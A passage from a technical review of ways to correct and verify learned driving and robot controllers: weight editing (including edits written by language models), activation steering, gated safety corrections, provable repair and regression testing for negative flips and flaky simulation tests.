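This worked much better in practice. After 10,000 successive edits, the Qwen3-8B language model gave the new answer in 91.3% of CounterFact cases and scored 70.5% on a general knowledge test, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000. But it gave the new answer to only 49.0% of rephrased questions, and its locality score was 8.8%. Locality was already only 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so the later edits account for little of the shortfall. By late 2026, researchers could prevent the collapse over thousands of edits, but they still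 had difficulty making each edit apply to the right cases.

### Language models as editors

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT introduced weight-space programming, in which a language model reads another network's weights and writes new ones. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), they report that editing 0.016% of a small language model's weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Another edit fixed a failing network that controlled a car in a physics game by changing 3.5% of its weights.

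These gains do not prove that the editor understood the network, because, as the same paper warns, a language model may find a useful edit by trying many candidates and keeping the best. A search that rewards only a higher test score may choose a correction with side effects outside the test. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of editing, found that language models could write working control networks from scratch but were not precise enough to patch large language models without serious damage elsewhere.

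Developers might be able to make networks easier to edit by rehearsing edits during training. Ropinski and Kranz (2026) tested this in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, with more than 2,600 editing attempts on image classifiers. They found that rehearsal substantially raised the success rate for networks that were otherwise hard to change. Developers of a driving system would have to do this before they knew which faults they would need to correct.

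### Repairing robots and a tractor

The strongest evidence for editing the weights of systems that move comes from robot arms. In *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, Coelho and Solowjow (2026) used a language-model agent to correct Pi0.5, a 3.35-billion-weight policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They chose failures in which the simulated robot repeatedly got stuck in a recognisable state, such as hovering above a bell without pressing it.

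The agent looked for a pattern of activations that marked this state. It then rewrote the connections of two neurons that were almost never active, so that they responded to the pattern and added a corrective movement. For the bell, the movement lowered the gripper. Each fix changed about 6,000 weights. The agent revised the fixes on one set of scenes and tested the final versions on new ones, with these results for the three successful fixes:

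| Task | Scenes | Passed before | Fixed | Broken | Passed after | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 200 | 113 | 41 | 13 | 141 | 88.5% |
| Press a bell | 300 | 262 | 29 | 1 | 290 | 99.6% |
| Put objects in a basket | 505 | 342 | 121 | 37 | 426 | 89.2% |

The improvements are unlikely to be the result of a lucky disturbance, since random edits of the same size had no consistent effect and reversing the bell edit increased hovering failures from 4 to 19 in 100 scenes. But the hammer and basket edits each caused failures in more than a tenth of the scenes that had worked before, even counting only the task that each edit was meant to improve. The agent failed to fix two other tasks. It may also run out of rarely active neurons to use for such corrections. In the version of Pi0.5 used for the hammer and bell, only six of the 73,728 neurons searched were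 almost never active, enough for three fixes of this kind.

Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, had a language model edit a robot policy's table of word representations, which raised the policy's success rate on rephrased instructions from 86.3% to 92.0%. They tested each edit on new cases, then decided whether to keep or reverse it.

The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how limited an edit is. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) compared several edits to a robot policy that misread its instructions. One edit changed only 8,056 weights, yet the robot closed its gripper during its first group of movements in 94% of trials. Another changed about 450 million weights, or 13.4% of the total, but most of those changes were very small.

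In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) had two language models adapt a steering network with 253 weights to a tractor whose steering responded more slowly than the one it had trained on. The original network failed on 352 of 512 simulated paths. After up to 25 rounds of proposals and simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra's version failed on none and Claude Fable 5.1's on one. Without simulated feedback, only two of Fable's ten attempts worked, and three made the network worse.

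The two models reached similar results in different ways. Astra changed 144 weights and kept much of the original network. Fable set 227 weights to zero and wrote a new controller in the remaining space, which was closer to a replacement than a repair. Both also wrote controllers from scratch, and all their controllers steered the real tractor without anyone intervening. But pure pursuit, a decades-old formula that steers towards a point further along the path, had slightly lower error in simulation than either repaired network.

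The tractor's network received a planned path and the state of the steering, but no camera images or information about other traffic. It was also small enough for a language model to read in full. Oksanen cites a study in which GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457. Driving models such as Alpamayo have billions of weights.

### Steering a model through its activations

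Engineers can also change a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

Here *h* is the activation at one layer, *d* is a direction associated with a behaviour, and α sets the strength. Setting α to zero restores the original network. If α stays fixed, the addition has the same effect as permanently changing the layer's constant terms, so this steering is closely related to a weight edit. It also affects every scene, unless something switches it on only when needed.

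*Words in Motion* (2024) applied this idea to motion-forecasting networks, which predict where nearby road users will go. Häon, Stocking and colleagues applied it to models that control robots in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They compared vectors inside the network with its representations of words, then grouped the vectors with related meanings. This gave them directions for properties such as speed, and they could strengthen these directions while the robot was acting.

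For driving, Gagvani and colleagues found that strengthening individual features in their camera-based planner predictably changed its sideways movement, curvature or braking. The more they strengthened a feature, the further the plan moved in the same direction. But because the images that activate a feature are a poor guide to what it does, engineers would have to strengthen each feature and measure the result before using it as a control. Even then, a reliable braking control would only make the car brake more, while the stop-sign car needs to brake for some cyclists and not others.

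No company appears to have publicly described correcting a deployed driving system by editing its weights in this way or by steering its activations. Waymo and comma.ai describe retraining instead. Companies publish too little to rule out private use, but research on applying these methods to networks that control steering is also at an early stage. Oksanen found no earlier study that had directly edited the weights of a trained steering network.

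### Why a driving behaviour is harder to specify than a fact

A fact such as the location of the Space Needle has a named subject and a short answer. An editor looks for the key where the name appears in the text and uses the answer to determine the new value. An instruction such as "wait for a crossing cyclist" has neither a named subject nor a short answer. Motzkus and Bernhard note that single neurons typically respond to several unrelated features, so engineers may not find one that represents only a crossing cyclist.

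Even if engineers found a suitable key, it would probably overlap with others. A crossing cyclist looks much like one standing on the pavement. If their keys were as similar as (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the simple edit would also apply 60% of its change to the stationary cyclist. As with replay, engineers could preserve the network's response to the stationary cyclist only by including such cases in advance.

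The correct output also varies with the situation. A car travelling at 5 m/s that must stop before a line needs to brake at about 0.8 m/s² with 15 m left, and at about 1.6 m/s² with 8 m left. If it is already standing at the line, it only has to stay there. Writing one fixed braking value into the network would be wrong in most of these cases. Engineers could write a correction that depends on speed and distance, but they would then be designing a small controller inside the network. Meng and colleagues tested only factual associations, not the spatial or numerical knowledge that a driving correction needs.

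Edits to driving behaviour are also harder to test than edits to facts. To test an edited fact, researchers can write a few rephrasings and a list of neighbouring subjects. But a crossing cyclist can approach at any speed, from either side and in any light, and the right response can change from waiting to going within a second.

The robot results suggest that editing works best when a fault occurs in a recognisable state and has a simple remedy. The car that stops at a sign and never leaves seems to fit, since it is stationary for a long time and needs to move. But an edit that made the car pull out after eight seconds at rest could also send it into the path of a cyclist it was right to wait for.

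## Can a correction be confined to the cases that need it, or proved?

A correction for the car that never leaves the stop sign should take effect when the junction is clear and do nothing while a cyclist is approaching. Retraining and weight edits cannot guarantee this. Some researchers therefore freeze the network and add a correction that applies only in certain states. Others change the controller and then prove that it meets a written requirement.

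### Sorting states by what the old policy can handle

Guan and Li's gated correction, recoverability policy editing (RPE), is based on two sets of states. The feasible set contains every state from which the original policy would stay safe forever if it kept driving. A car can be safe now but outside this set because the policy is about to crash it. The recoverable set contains the states outside the feasible set from which a corrected policy could safely bring the car back into it.

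Suppose a van blocks the lane and the car is approaching at 10 m/s. The original policy never brakes harder than 2 m/s², so it needs 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 m to stop. The brakes can deliver 8 m/s², which would stop the car in 6.25 m.

| Distance to the van | Original policy | With a correction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m or more | stops in time | not needed | feasible |
| Between 6.25 m and 25 m | hits the van | can stop in time | recoverable |
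| Less than 6.25 m | hits the van | hits the van | neither |

At 15 m, the correction brakes at 8 m/s² for 0.4 seconds. The car is then travelling at 6.8 m/s with 11.6 m left, which is enough distance for the original policy to stop it at its usual 2 m/s². The correction can therefore switch off while the car is still moving.

A shield or predictive safety filter checks whether any safe plan remains. RPE aims only to return the car to states the existing policy can handle, so the correction does not have to learn to drive, but it ignores escape routes that lead anywhere else. Guan and Li found this problem in a simplified test on a motorway with an on-ramp and roadworks. From parts of the on-ramp, the car could have stayed safe but could not get back to the part of the road where the original policy worked.

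### Estimating the two sets

In a simple model, a program can calculate the feasible set exactly. It starts with every state that is safe now, then removes each state where the original policy's next step would leave the set. It repeats this until nothing changes. The first pass removes states one step from a crash, the second removes states two steps away, and so on.

For the recoverable set, the program gives each state *s* a score:

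*G*(*s*) = β<sup>τ</sup>

Here τ is the number of steps the corrected policy needs to get back to the feasible set, and β is slightly less than 1. If β is 0.99, a state that needs 10 steps scores 0.90 and one that needs 50 scores 0.61. If the car reaches an unsafe state first, or never gets back, the score is zero.

The scores depend on the correction, which is still being trained, so Guan and Li alternate between scoring the current correction and adjusting it so that it leads to states with higher scores. They prove that this process ends with a correction that recovers from every recoverable state as fast as possible.

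Real traffic has too many states for an exact calculation, so two neural networks estimate the sets. The feasibility network *F* learns from simulated drives by the original policy. If a drive ends without a collision or the car leaving the road, all its states get the label 1. Otherwise, all the states up to the failure get the label 0. The input to *F* is the original policy's internal features, so it probably can't detect a danger that those features leave out. The second network, which estimates *G*, learns from recovery attempts, with a reward of 1 for getting back to the feasible set and 0 otherwise.

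Reinforcement learning trains the correction δ on the same attempts, while the original weights stay frozen. The correction shifts the planned path at points 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds ahead, and the shift falls to zero before 3 seconds. The gate *g* opens when *F* is below 0.3 and *G* is at least 0.1. It closes only when *F* rises above 0.9, which keeps it from switching rapidly on and off.

### Two seconds of correction at a junction

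In one nuPlan scenario outside the training data, the car is approaching a red light when another vehicle pulls into its path from the side. The original policy slows for the light, brakes harder when the other vehicle moves off, and collides with it. With RPE, the gate opens three times for a total of 2.1 seconds. The car speeds up each time and gets past with 53 cm to spare. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two interventions, the car crashed. Without the third, it still got past with 45 cm to spare.

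This result depends on what counts as unsafe. RPE's training penalises collisions and leaving the road, but does nothing to discourage speeding up towards a red light. Guan and Li do not say whether the light had changed by the time the car went through. The other vehicle followed its recorded path regardless of what the car did, while a real driver might have braked or sped up.

### What the correction fixed and broke

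Guan and Li tested RPE on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, including many rare and dangerous ones. The original policy drove safely in 1,464 of them. For comparison, they retrained all the policy's weights for safety with reinforcement learning, using the same training scenarios.

| | Original policy | RPE | Reinforcement learning on all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios repaired, out of 244 | | 117 (48.0%) | 111 (45.5%) |
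| Safe scenarios still safe, out of 1,464 | | 1,451 (99.1%) | 871 (59.5%) |
| Safe scenarios broken | | 13 | 593 |
| Total safe, out of 1,708 | 1,464 (85.7%) | 1,568 (91.8%) | 982 (57.5%) |

The two methods repaired almost the same number of scenarios, but the retrained policy broke more than five scenarios for each one it fixed. RPE changed the average comfort, efficiency and compliance scores in the originally safe scenarios by less than half a point out of 100. The retrained policy drove more efficiently but scored much lower on comfort and compliance.

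The comparison probably exaggerates RPE's advantage over fine-tuning. The fine-tuned policy learned only from scenarios the original had failed, and Guan and Li mention no replay of ordinary driving and no penalty for moving away from the old policy. In *ContinualDrive*, replay prevented most of one planner's losses, so fine-tuning with replay might have broken far fewer than 593 scenarios.

In theory, RPE should not have broken any. If the original policy can drive a scenario safely, the car is always in the feasible set, the gate stays closed, and the output matches the original policy's. But the proof assumes that both sets are known exactly and that the dynamics are deterministic, so the current state and the car's action fully determine what happens next. The experiment used learned estimates and fixed thresholds instead of exact sets. The estimates came from drives of limited length,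 so a state that would have led to a crash soon after the end of a drive counted as safe. On a real road, a car's observations also don't determine what other drivers will do.

The gate opened at least once in 5.81% of the originally safe scenarios, or about 85. The 13 broken scenarios should all be among these, because a closed gate changes nothing. About 15% of the safe scenarios in which the gate opened therefore became failures. Guan and Li do not explain the 13 failures, but false alarms are a likely cause. If *F* gives a value of 0.25 to a state that the original policy could have handled, the gate can open and apply a correction trained only on states that looked dangerous. The car may then end up in a state that neither the policy nor the correction can handle.

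The gate can also stay closed when a correction is needed. It never opened in about 42 of the 244 unsafe scenarios. It opened in the other 202, and the correction prevented a failure in 117 of those. In some of the rest, failure may have been unavoidable, and the guarantee does not cover such cases. Even for recoverable states, the guarantee applies to the idealised method with exact sets, not to the networks tested.

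### Proving a repair for chosen inputs

To prove that a network behaves correctly, engineers need a requirement that a computer can check, such as "brake at 3 m/s² or more for every gap between 5 m and 15 m". They cannot test every gap, because the range contains infinitely many. But many networks are piecewise linear, so their output follows a straight line until one of their units switches on or off. A straight line has its highest and lowest values at its ends, so if the requirement holds at both ends of a piece, it holds everywhere in between.

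Suppose a network's braking output for a gap of *d* metres is

*w* × max(0, 20 − *d*) + *c*

with *w* = 0.2 and *c* = 0. It brakes at 3 m/s² when the gap is 5 m, but only at 1 m/s² when the gap is 15 m. The output is a straight line between these points, so a repair has to satisfy two conditions, 15*w* + *c* ≥ 3 and 5*w* + *c* ≥ 3. The smallest total change to the two weights raises *w* to 0.6. The network now meets the requirement, but it brakes at 9 m/s² when the gap is 5 m, which is an emergency stop.

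Engineers could add an upper limit of 6 m/s² for the same range. The smallest repair is then *w* = 0.3 and *c* = 1.5. This satisfies both limits, but the car now brakes at 1.5 m/s² even when the road ahead is empty. The proof is still correct because no requirement covers empty roads.

In a network with many layers, changing an early weight can switch later units on or off, so the output no longer changes in proportion to the weight. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) avoids this problem by using two linked copies of the network. One copy keeps the old weights and determines which units are on, while the other uses the edited weights to produce the output. If only one layer is edited, the output depends linearly on that layer's new weights, so a standard solver can find the smallest change to the layer that meets the requirement, or show that none exists.

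This method can repair many kinds of network on a list of individual inputs. To repair a whole region of inputs, it needs a piecewise-linear network and must divide the region into pieces on which the network is linear. The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the region's dimension. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier on individual pictures, but their region repairs covered only lines and flat two-dimensional slices of the input space. One of those region repairs was to a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions.

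*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) also changes one layer at a time, but it tries to preserve the network's other behaviour. Its solver looks for weights that meet the requirement while keeping both the error on the original task and the largest weight change small. For each training sample, the solver has to work out whether each later unit is on or off, which makes large networks difficult to repair.

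In one test, Majd and colleagues repaired a robot controller with two hidden layers of 10 units each. The controller received the robot's position and heading, and the repair had to keep the robot away from a round obstacle. The repaired robot avoided the obstacle in simulation, but the solver enforced the rule only at states sampled from 100 reference drives, so this does not prove that the robot is safe between those states. The largest network they repaired was another aircraft collision-avoidance network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. They corrected sets of wrong recommendations by changing only its last layer. They give no running times.

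### From single outputs to whole drives

A car can choose an acceptable action at every moment and still reach a state in which a crash is unavoidable. A repair that covers only individual outputs may therefore come too late to prevent the crash. *AutoRepair* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) looks for the point in a simulated drive at which the controller should have acted differently. In the paper's example, a car with adaptive cruise control gets too close to the one ahead. AutoRepair finds when the gap was too small, then searches for a replacement control signal that would have prevented this, such as braking earlier. It reruns the drive with the replacement and adds the result to the controller's training data. The corrected drive keeps the required gap, but retraining on it does not guarantee that the controller will do the same.

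Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Safe-by-Repair*, set a stricter requirement. A repair must correct the controller's unsafe action in one known state and keep the controller safe for a fixed number of steps from every state in a set that a verifier has already approved. Their method works only with a type of network in which each linear piece has its own weights, so it can change the faulty piece directly. Extra constraints ensure that the new piece takes effect in the right place. They tested the method on a simple model of a four-wheeled car.

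### Protecting states that already have a proof

*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to more common networks. Its method, incremental simulated annealing repair (ISAR), divides the possible starting states into small regions. A verifier then tries to prove that the controller succeeds from every state in each region. It never approves a faulty region, but it can fail to approve a good one, so the researchers also simulate 100 starts in each region to look for failures.

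ISAR makes random changes to the controller's weights and scores each new version as

average margin over failing starts + λ × average log margin over protected starts

The margin measures by how much a run meets the requirement, and λ sets how heavily protection is weighted. As a protected start's margin approaches zero, the logarithm of that margin falls steeply, so the score drops well before the start fails. ISAR also rejects any version that fails from a sampled protected start. It sometimes accepts a slightly lower score, especially early on, so the search doesn't get stuck. The verifier is too slow to run during the search, so it checks the regions only before and after.

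In one test, a simulated underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 m and 50 m from a pipe for 30 seconds. Its controller had two hidden layers of 32 units and received only the distance and heading. The other test was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car has to climb out of a valley, here within 110 seconds. Its controller had two hidden layers of 16 units, and the car's state was its position and speed. The table shows the number of starting regions in each category.

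| | Underwater vehicle, before | Underwater vehicle, after | Mountain Car, before | Mountain Car, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 141 | 173 | 366 | 469 |
| No proof, but no failure found | 963 | 1,661 | 11 | 21 |
| Failure found | 896 | 166 | 523 | 410 |

ISAR preserved the proof for every region that had one before the repair. The same search without protection lost the proofs for 9 regions for the underwater vehicle and 29 for Mountain Car. But protection made some repairs impossible. In Mountain Car, ISAR repaired 123 failing regions, while the unprotected search repaired 189.

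Lu and colleagues report that ISAR repaired 730 of the underwater vehicle's 896 failing regions (81.4%), counting a region as repaired when all 100 simulated starts succeeded. The number of regions with a proof rose by only 32. ISAR protects proved regions and those it has already repaired, but not regions that began with neither a proof nor a known failure. In Mountain Car, it repaired 123 failing regions, but the total number of failing regions fell by only 113. If the published counts are correct, 10 of the 11 unprotected regions began to fail.

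The verifier took most of the computing time, averaging almost 4 minutes per region for the underwater vehicle and 33 minutes for Mountain Car. At those rates, checking every region once takes about 130 hours of processor time for the vehicle and 490 hours for Mountain Car, although the work can run on many processors at once. The search for a repair for the underwater vehicle took seven rounds of about 4 minutes each.

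### Using a failed proof to design the repair

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) run the verifier during the repair and use failed checks to decide what to change. Their method, ReachECO, works on learned controllers that divide the possible states into cells and apply one fixed action in each cell. The verifier begins with a box of starting states. It calculates a box that contains every state the system could reach one step later, then repeats the calculation from that box. If no box touches a forbidden state, the controller is safe.

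Suppose the box at step 12 includes a collision with the car ahead. ReachECO tries other actions at that step. If the car is already too close for any of them to prevent the collision, ReachECO goes back to step 11 and looks for an action that allows two safe steps, and so on. Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one set of actions that prevents all of them and stays close to the original controller. The verifier then checks the new controller.

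The finished patch has almost the same form as RPE:

π′(*s*) = π(*s*) + Σ *g*<sub>q</sub>(*s*) Δ<sub>q</sub>

Here *g*<sub>q</sub> is 1 when the state is in repaired cell *q* and 0 otherwise, and Δ<sub>q</sub> is the change to that cell's action. RPE's gate depends on two learned estimates, but this one depends only on which cell the state is in. The controller's output therefore stays exactly the same outside the repaired cells.

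| Task | State variables | Requirement proved | Controllers proved safe | Time for repair and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | distance, relative speed | never hit the car ahead | 5 of 5 | 19 seconds on average |
| Docking a spacecraft | two for position, two for velocity | obey a speed limit that tightens near the dock | 3 of 3 | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Steering past two obstacles | two for position, heading, speed | reach the goal without touching either | 1 of 1 | 42 seconds |

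The controllers are small. The car-following controller has two layers of 128 lookup tables, each turning six binary inputs into one output. Before the repair, the five versions crashed in 12–33% of simulated runs. The proof covers about 96% of the starting states from which braking could still prevent a crash, and it holds for runs of any length.

The repair was faster and more limited when Kresse and colleagues told the program exactly which states made a crash unavoidable, taking 2 seconds and changing the controller's output in 8.2% of states. Retraining the controllers with the same information until they passed verification took 25 seconds and changed the output in 96.9% of states.

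These results come from a very simplified version of driving. The car ahead never changes speed, and the controlled car can brake at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration due to gravity. When closing at 20 m/s, it needs a gap of 2 m to avoid a collision, whereas a car that brakes at 8 m/s² would need 25 m.

A proof can also require changes that may not be necessary. The obstacle controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe until ReachECO changed 39 cells. The simulated car almost never entered some of those cells. The verifier may have found rare failures that the simulations missed, but its boxes also include some states the car cannot reach, so those failures may not exist.

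### Proving that two versions behave alike

Engineers who update a network may also want to prove that its output has barely changed in the cases they did not mean to correct. Calculating the difference between the two versions directly is much more useful for this than calculating each version's range of outputs separately. Suppose the old network's output is 1.00*x* and the new one's is 1.01*x*, where *x* lies between 0 and 10. Subtracting the old formula from the new one gives 0.01*x*, which is never more than 0.1. The separate ranges, 0 to 10 and 0 to 10.1, would allow a difference of up to 10.1.

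Differential verification tracks this difference through the layers of both networks. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) developed one such method, *ReluDiff*, to check compressed networks, for example after rounding the weights. It calculates limits on the difference between matching units in each layer. If the final limits are too loose, it splits the input range into smaller parts and tries again. The tests included small networks for aircraft collision avoidance and handwritten digit recognition. The method works best when the two networks have the same structure and similar weights, so it suits a small edit better than a complete retraining.

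Engineers could try to prove that an update to a small driving controller changes its acceleration by no more than 0.1 m/s² when no cyclist is nearby. But small differences add up. An extra 0.1 m/s² for 10 seconds puts the car 5 m further along the road, where it may face a different situation. The proof also wouldn't show whether the update handles cyclists correctly, since the output is supposed to change when a cyclist is nearby.

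### Why the proofs do not cover camera-based driving

The closed-loop proofs by Lu and colleagues and by Kresse and colleagues all concern small controllers with two to four state variables. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells for two variables, 100 million for four, and 10<sup>20</sup> for ten. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more variables the most important challenge for future work.

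A proof about a whole drive also needs equations for what happens next, so faster computers alone would not solve the problem. These equations are easy to write for a car following another at constant speed. For a camera-based policy, they would have to describe every image the cameras might produce next, accounting for where a cyclist might go and how the light might change.

The requirement must also refer to the network's inputs. "Keep the distance above zero" works if distance is one of the inputs. To prove that a camera-based car waits for crossing cyclists, engineers would have to define exactly which images show a crossing cyclist. They have no such definition, which is why they train networks to recognise cyclists.

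Engineers could still use these methods on a small part of a driving system, such as a learned cruise control that receives measurements of speed and the gap to the car ahead. The proof would hold only if those measurements were accurate and the car ahead behaved as the equations assumed.

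## How do testers tell whether a new version has got worse?

Developers cannot prove that a camera-based policy will wait for every cyclist, so they test each new version and compare it with the old one. Suppose the stop-sign car's developers run both versions through the same 10,000 simulated scenarios. The old version passes 95% of them and the new one passes 96%, but the new version may still fail some scenarios that the old one passed.

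### What the average score hides

Matching the results scenario by scenario gives four groups:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,450 | 50 |
| Old version fails | 150 | 350 |

The update repaired 150 scenarios and broke 50. Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the share of all scenarios that the update broke, which is 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models, divides only by the cases the old version got right, which gives 50 out of 9,500, or 0.53%. If the old version had passed only half the scenarios, the second definition would give a rate twice as high as the first, so readers need to know which one a paper uses.

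McNemar's test checks whether the repairs outnumber the breakages by more than chance would explain. It uses only the 200 scenarios whose results changed. If the update made no overall difference, each of these would be as likely to be a repair as a breakage. With *b* repairs and *c* breakages, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (150 − 50)² / 200 = 50

If the two versions were equally good, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 50 is very strong evidence that the new version passes more scenarios of this kind. Comparing the two pass rates without matching the scenarios would give only about 11.6 on the same scale.

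However, the test treats every scenario as separate evidence and every failure as equally bad. If 40 of the repairs are variations on one junction, they may amount to a single repair. Suppose also that the update breaks 50 scenarios, but only because the car brakes at 3.1 m/s² instead of 2.9 and narrowly exceeds a comfort limit, which would hurt nobody. If the update also breaks a 51st scenario, in which the car now pulls out in front of a cyclist, the statistic falls only from 50 to 48.8.

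The count also doesn't reflect how often each scenario occurs on the road. If a fleet drives a million miles a week and meets that cyclist once every 10,000 miles, the one dangerous flip happens about 100 times a week.

Testers therefore have to look at what broke as well as how much. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo does this. The company predicts collision rates separately for each level of severity and reviews events involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as a group. It also assesses each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause.

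### Building a regression suite

A regression suite is the set of tests that developers repeat on every new version. The obvious tests to include first are past failures. After correcting the stop-sign car, its developers would keep the cyclist's approach as a permanent test and add variations in which the cyclist rides faster, comes from the other side or appears at dusk. They also need to include situations that the old version handled well, such as the cyclist standing on the pavement, because only those can become negative flips.

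Sorting the scenarios into categories shows where an update made driving worse. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 scenarios involve cyclists, including 30 of the 50 newly broken ones. If the update fixed no cyclist scenarios, the pass rate for that category could fall from 95% to 80% while the overall rate rose.

Waymo sets a separate pass mark for each group of collision-avoidance scenarios, according to Favarò and colleagues. In these tests, another road user creates the danger. Waymo compares its software with a reference model of driver behaviour, such as one that represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. The software's score depends on whether it avoids more collisions than the model and how severe the remaining ones are.

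A pass or fail result can miss a loss of safety margin. If the old version crossed 2 m behind a cyclist and the new one crosses 30 cm behind, both may pass the test. Testers could see the margin shrink if they also recorded the smallest gap in each scenario. Similarly, a new image classifier may still label an image correctly but fail on a deliberately altered copy that did not fool the old one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls this a robustness negative flip.

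Developers also need to keep some cases out of training. If they retrain the network on a recording and then test it on the same recording, a pass may mean only that it has learned that one example. Even cases kept out of training lose their value if developers use them repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose 20 new versions are no better than the old one, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking better by luck. The chance that at least one looks better is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%.

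*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends recording the results that guided development separately from the evidence reserved for independent assessment. If developers repeatedly tune a robot against the same tests, they need either fresh evidence or a statistical correction. For a driving system, this means keeping a fixed test suite to compare versions and regularly collecting new cases that no developer has used.

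### Choosing which tests to run

At 20 seconds each, 10,000 scenarios take about 56 hours on one machine running in real time. Developers who change the software every day can use many machines, run only some of the scenarios, or run the most useful scenarios first.

In ordinary software, engineers can select the tests that exercise the code they changed. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so developers can't rule out tests this way. Guan and Li's gated correction is an exception because, in a deterministic simulator, it can change the results only of scenarios in which the gate opens.

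Researchers have tried to predict which driving tests are worth running. *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (2021) describes a search program that orders tests using features of the virtual road known before each test begins, so that quick and varied tests come first. The method worked with two driving programs, and ordering the tests took negligible time compared with running them.

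Other methods use more than the shape of the road. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one that uses attributes such as speed, throttle and weather to search for scenarios likely to end in a collision. SDC-Scissor, a tool in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), trains a model to recognise tests unlikely to find a fault, so developers can skip them.

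These methods are better for finding faults quickly than for showing that an update broke nothing. A random tenth of the suite would contain about 5 of the 50 broken scenarios, enough to show that something had gone wrong, but it would have only a 10% chance of including the one with the cyclist. A selector trained on old failures might do better, but it could miss a new kind of failure because no earlier version had it.

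Developers also cannot rely on a network's uncertainty to find the flips. Yan and colleagues found that the images on which their new classifier regressed tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many other images. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no signal that works across language-model updates. The safest course before a release is to run the whole test suite.

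### When the same test gives different results

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to the software. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel among the causes, although simulators are supposed to prevent such variation by fixing their random choices in advance.

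Estimates of how many simulation tests are flaky differ widely. The developers of SDC-Scissor found that 1–5% of their tests were flaky, depending on how they defined a failure. A study by Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). It attributes this to unintended variation in the simulator, including bugs and the rendering engine.

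Even at the low estimate, flaky scenarios could account for many apparent regressions. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 scenarios are flaky and each of these passes half the time. If testers run the same version twice, about 25 scenarios will seem to break and another 25 will seem to recover. At 5%, about 125 will seem to break, more than twice the 50 breakages in the example, and another 125 will seem to recover. Testers can measure this noise by running the old version twice and comparing the results before they compare it with the new one.

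Testers can also repeat each test, but this takes many runs. A version that fails a scenario one time in ten has a 73% chance of passing all three runs if the scenario is run three times. They need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Running all 10,000 scenarios 29 times would take one machine about 67 days. Repeating only the 200 changed scenarios with both versions would take less than three days, but would miss any scenario that the new version had passed by luck.

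Some researchers discard flaky tests, as SDC-Scissor's developers did when they built their data set. This keeps false alarms from blocking a release, a problem that *SensoDat* (2024) describes in pipelines that build and test software automatically. But a test can also be flaky because the car misses a cyclist by only a few centimetres, so a tiny variation in the simulator can turn a pass into a collision. Discarding that test would remove one of the closest near misses from the suite.

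*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) combines the results of several simulators, on the assumption that a result is more reliable when they agree. Agreement can reduce the effect of one simulator's quirks, but it does not show that the simulated road behaves like a real one.

### Training a network to keep its old successes

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. A common starting point is distillation, which trains a new network to match the outputs of an old one. Ordinary distillation copies the old network's mistakes along with its successes. Yan and colleagues' version, focal distillation, puts more weight on the examples that the old network got right:

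*L* = *L*<sub>task</sub> + λ Σ (α + β*c*<sub>i</sub>) *D*<sub>i</sub>

Here *L*<sub>task</sub> is the ordinary training loss, *D*<sub>i</sub> measures how far the two networks' outputs differ on example *i*, and *c*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the old network was right on that example and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for differing from the old network is weighted six times as heavily on examples the old network got right as on those it got wrong.

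The researchers tested this on image classification. The old network misclassified 30.24% of the test images, and each new one had the same design.

| How they trained the new network | Error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on images the old network got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |

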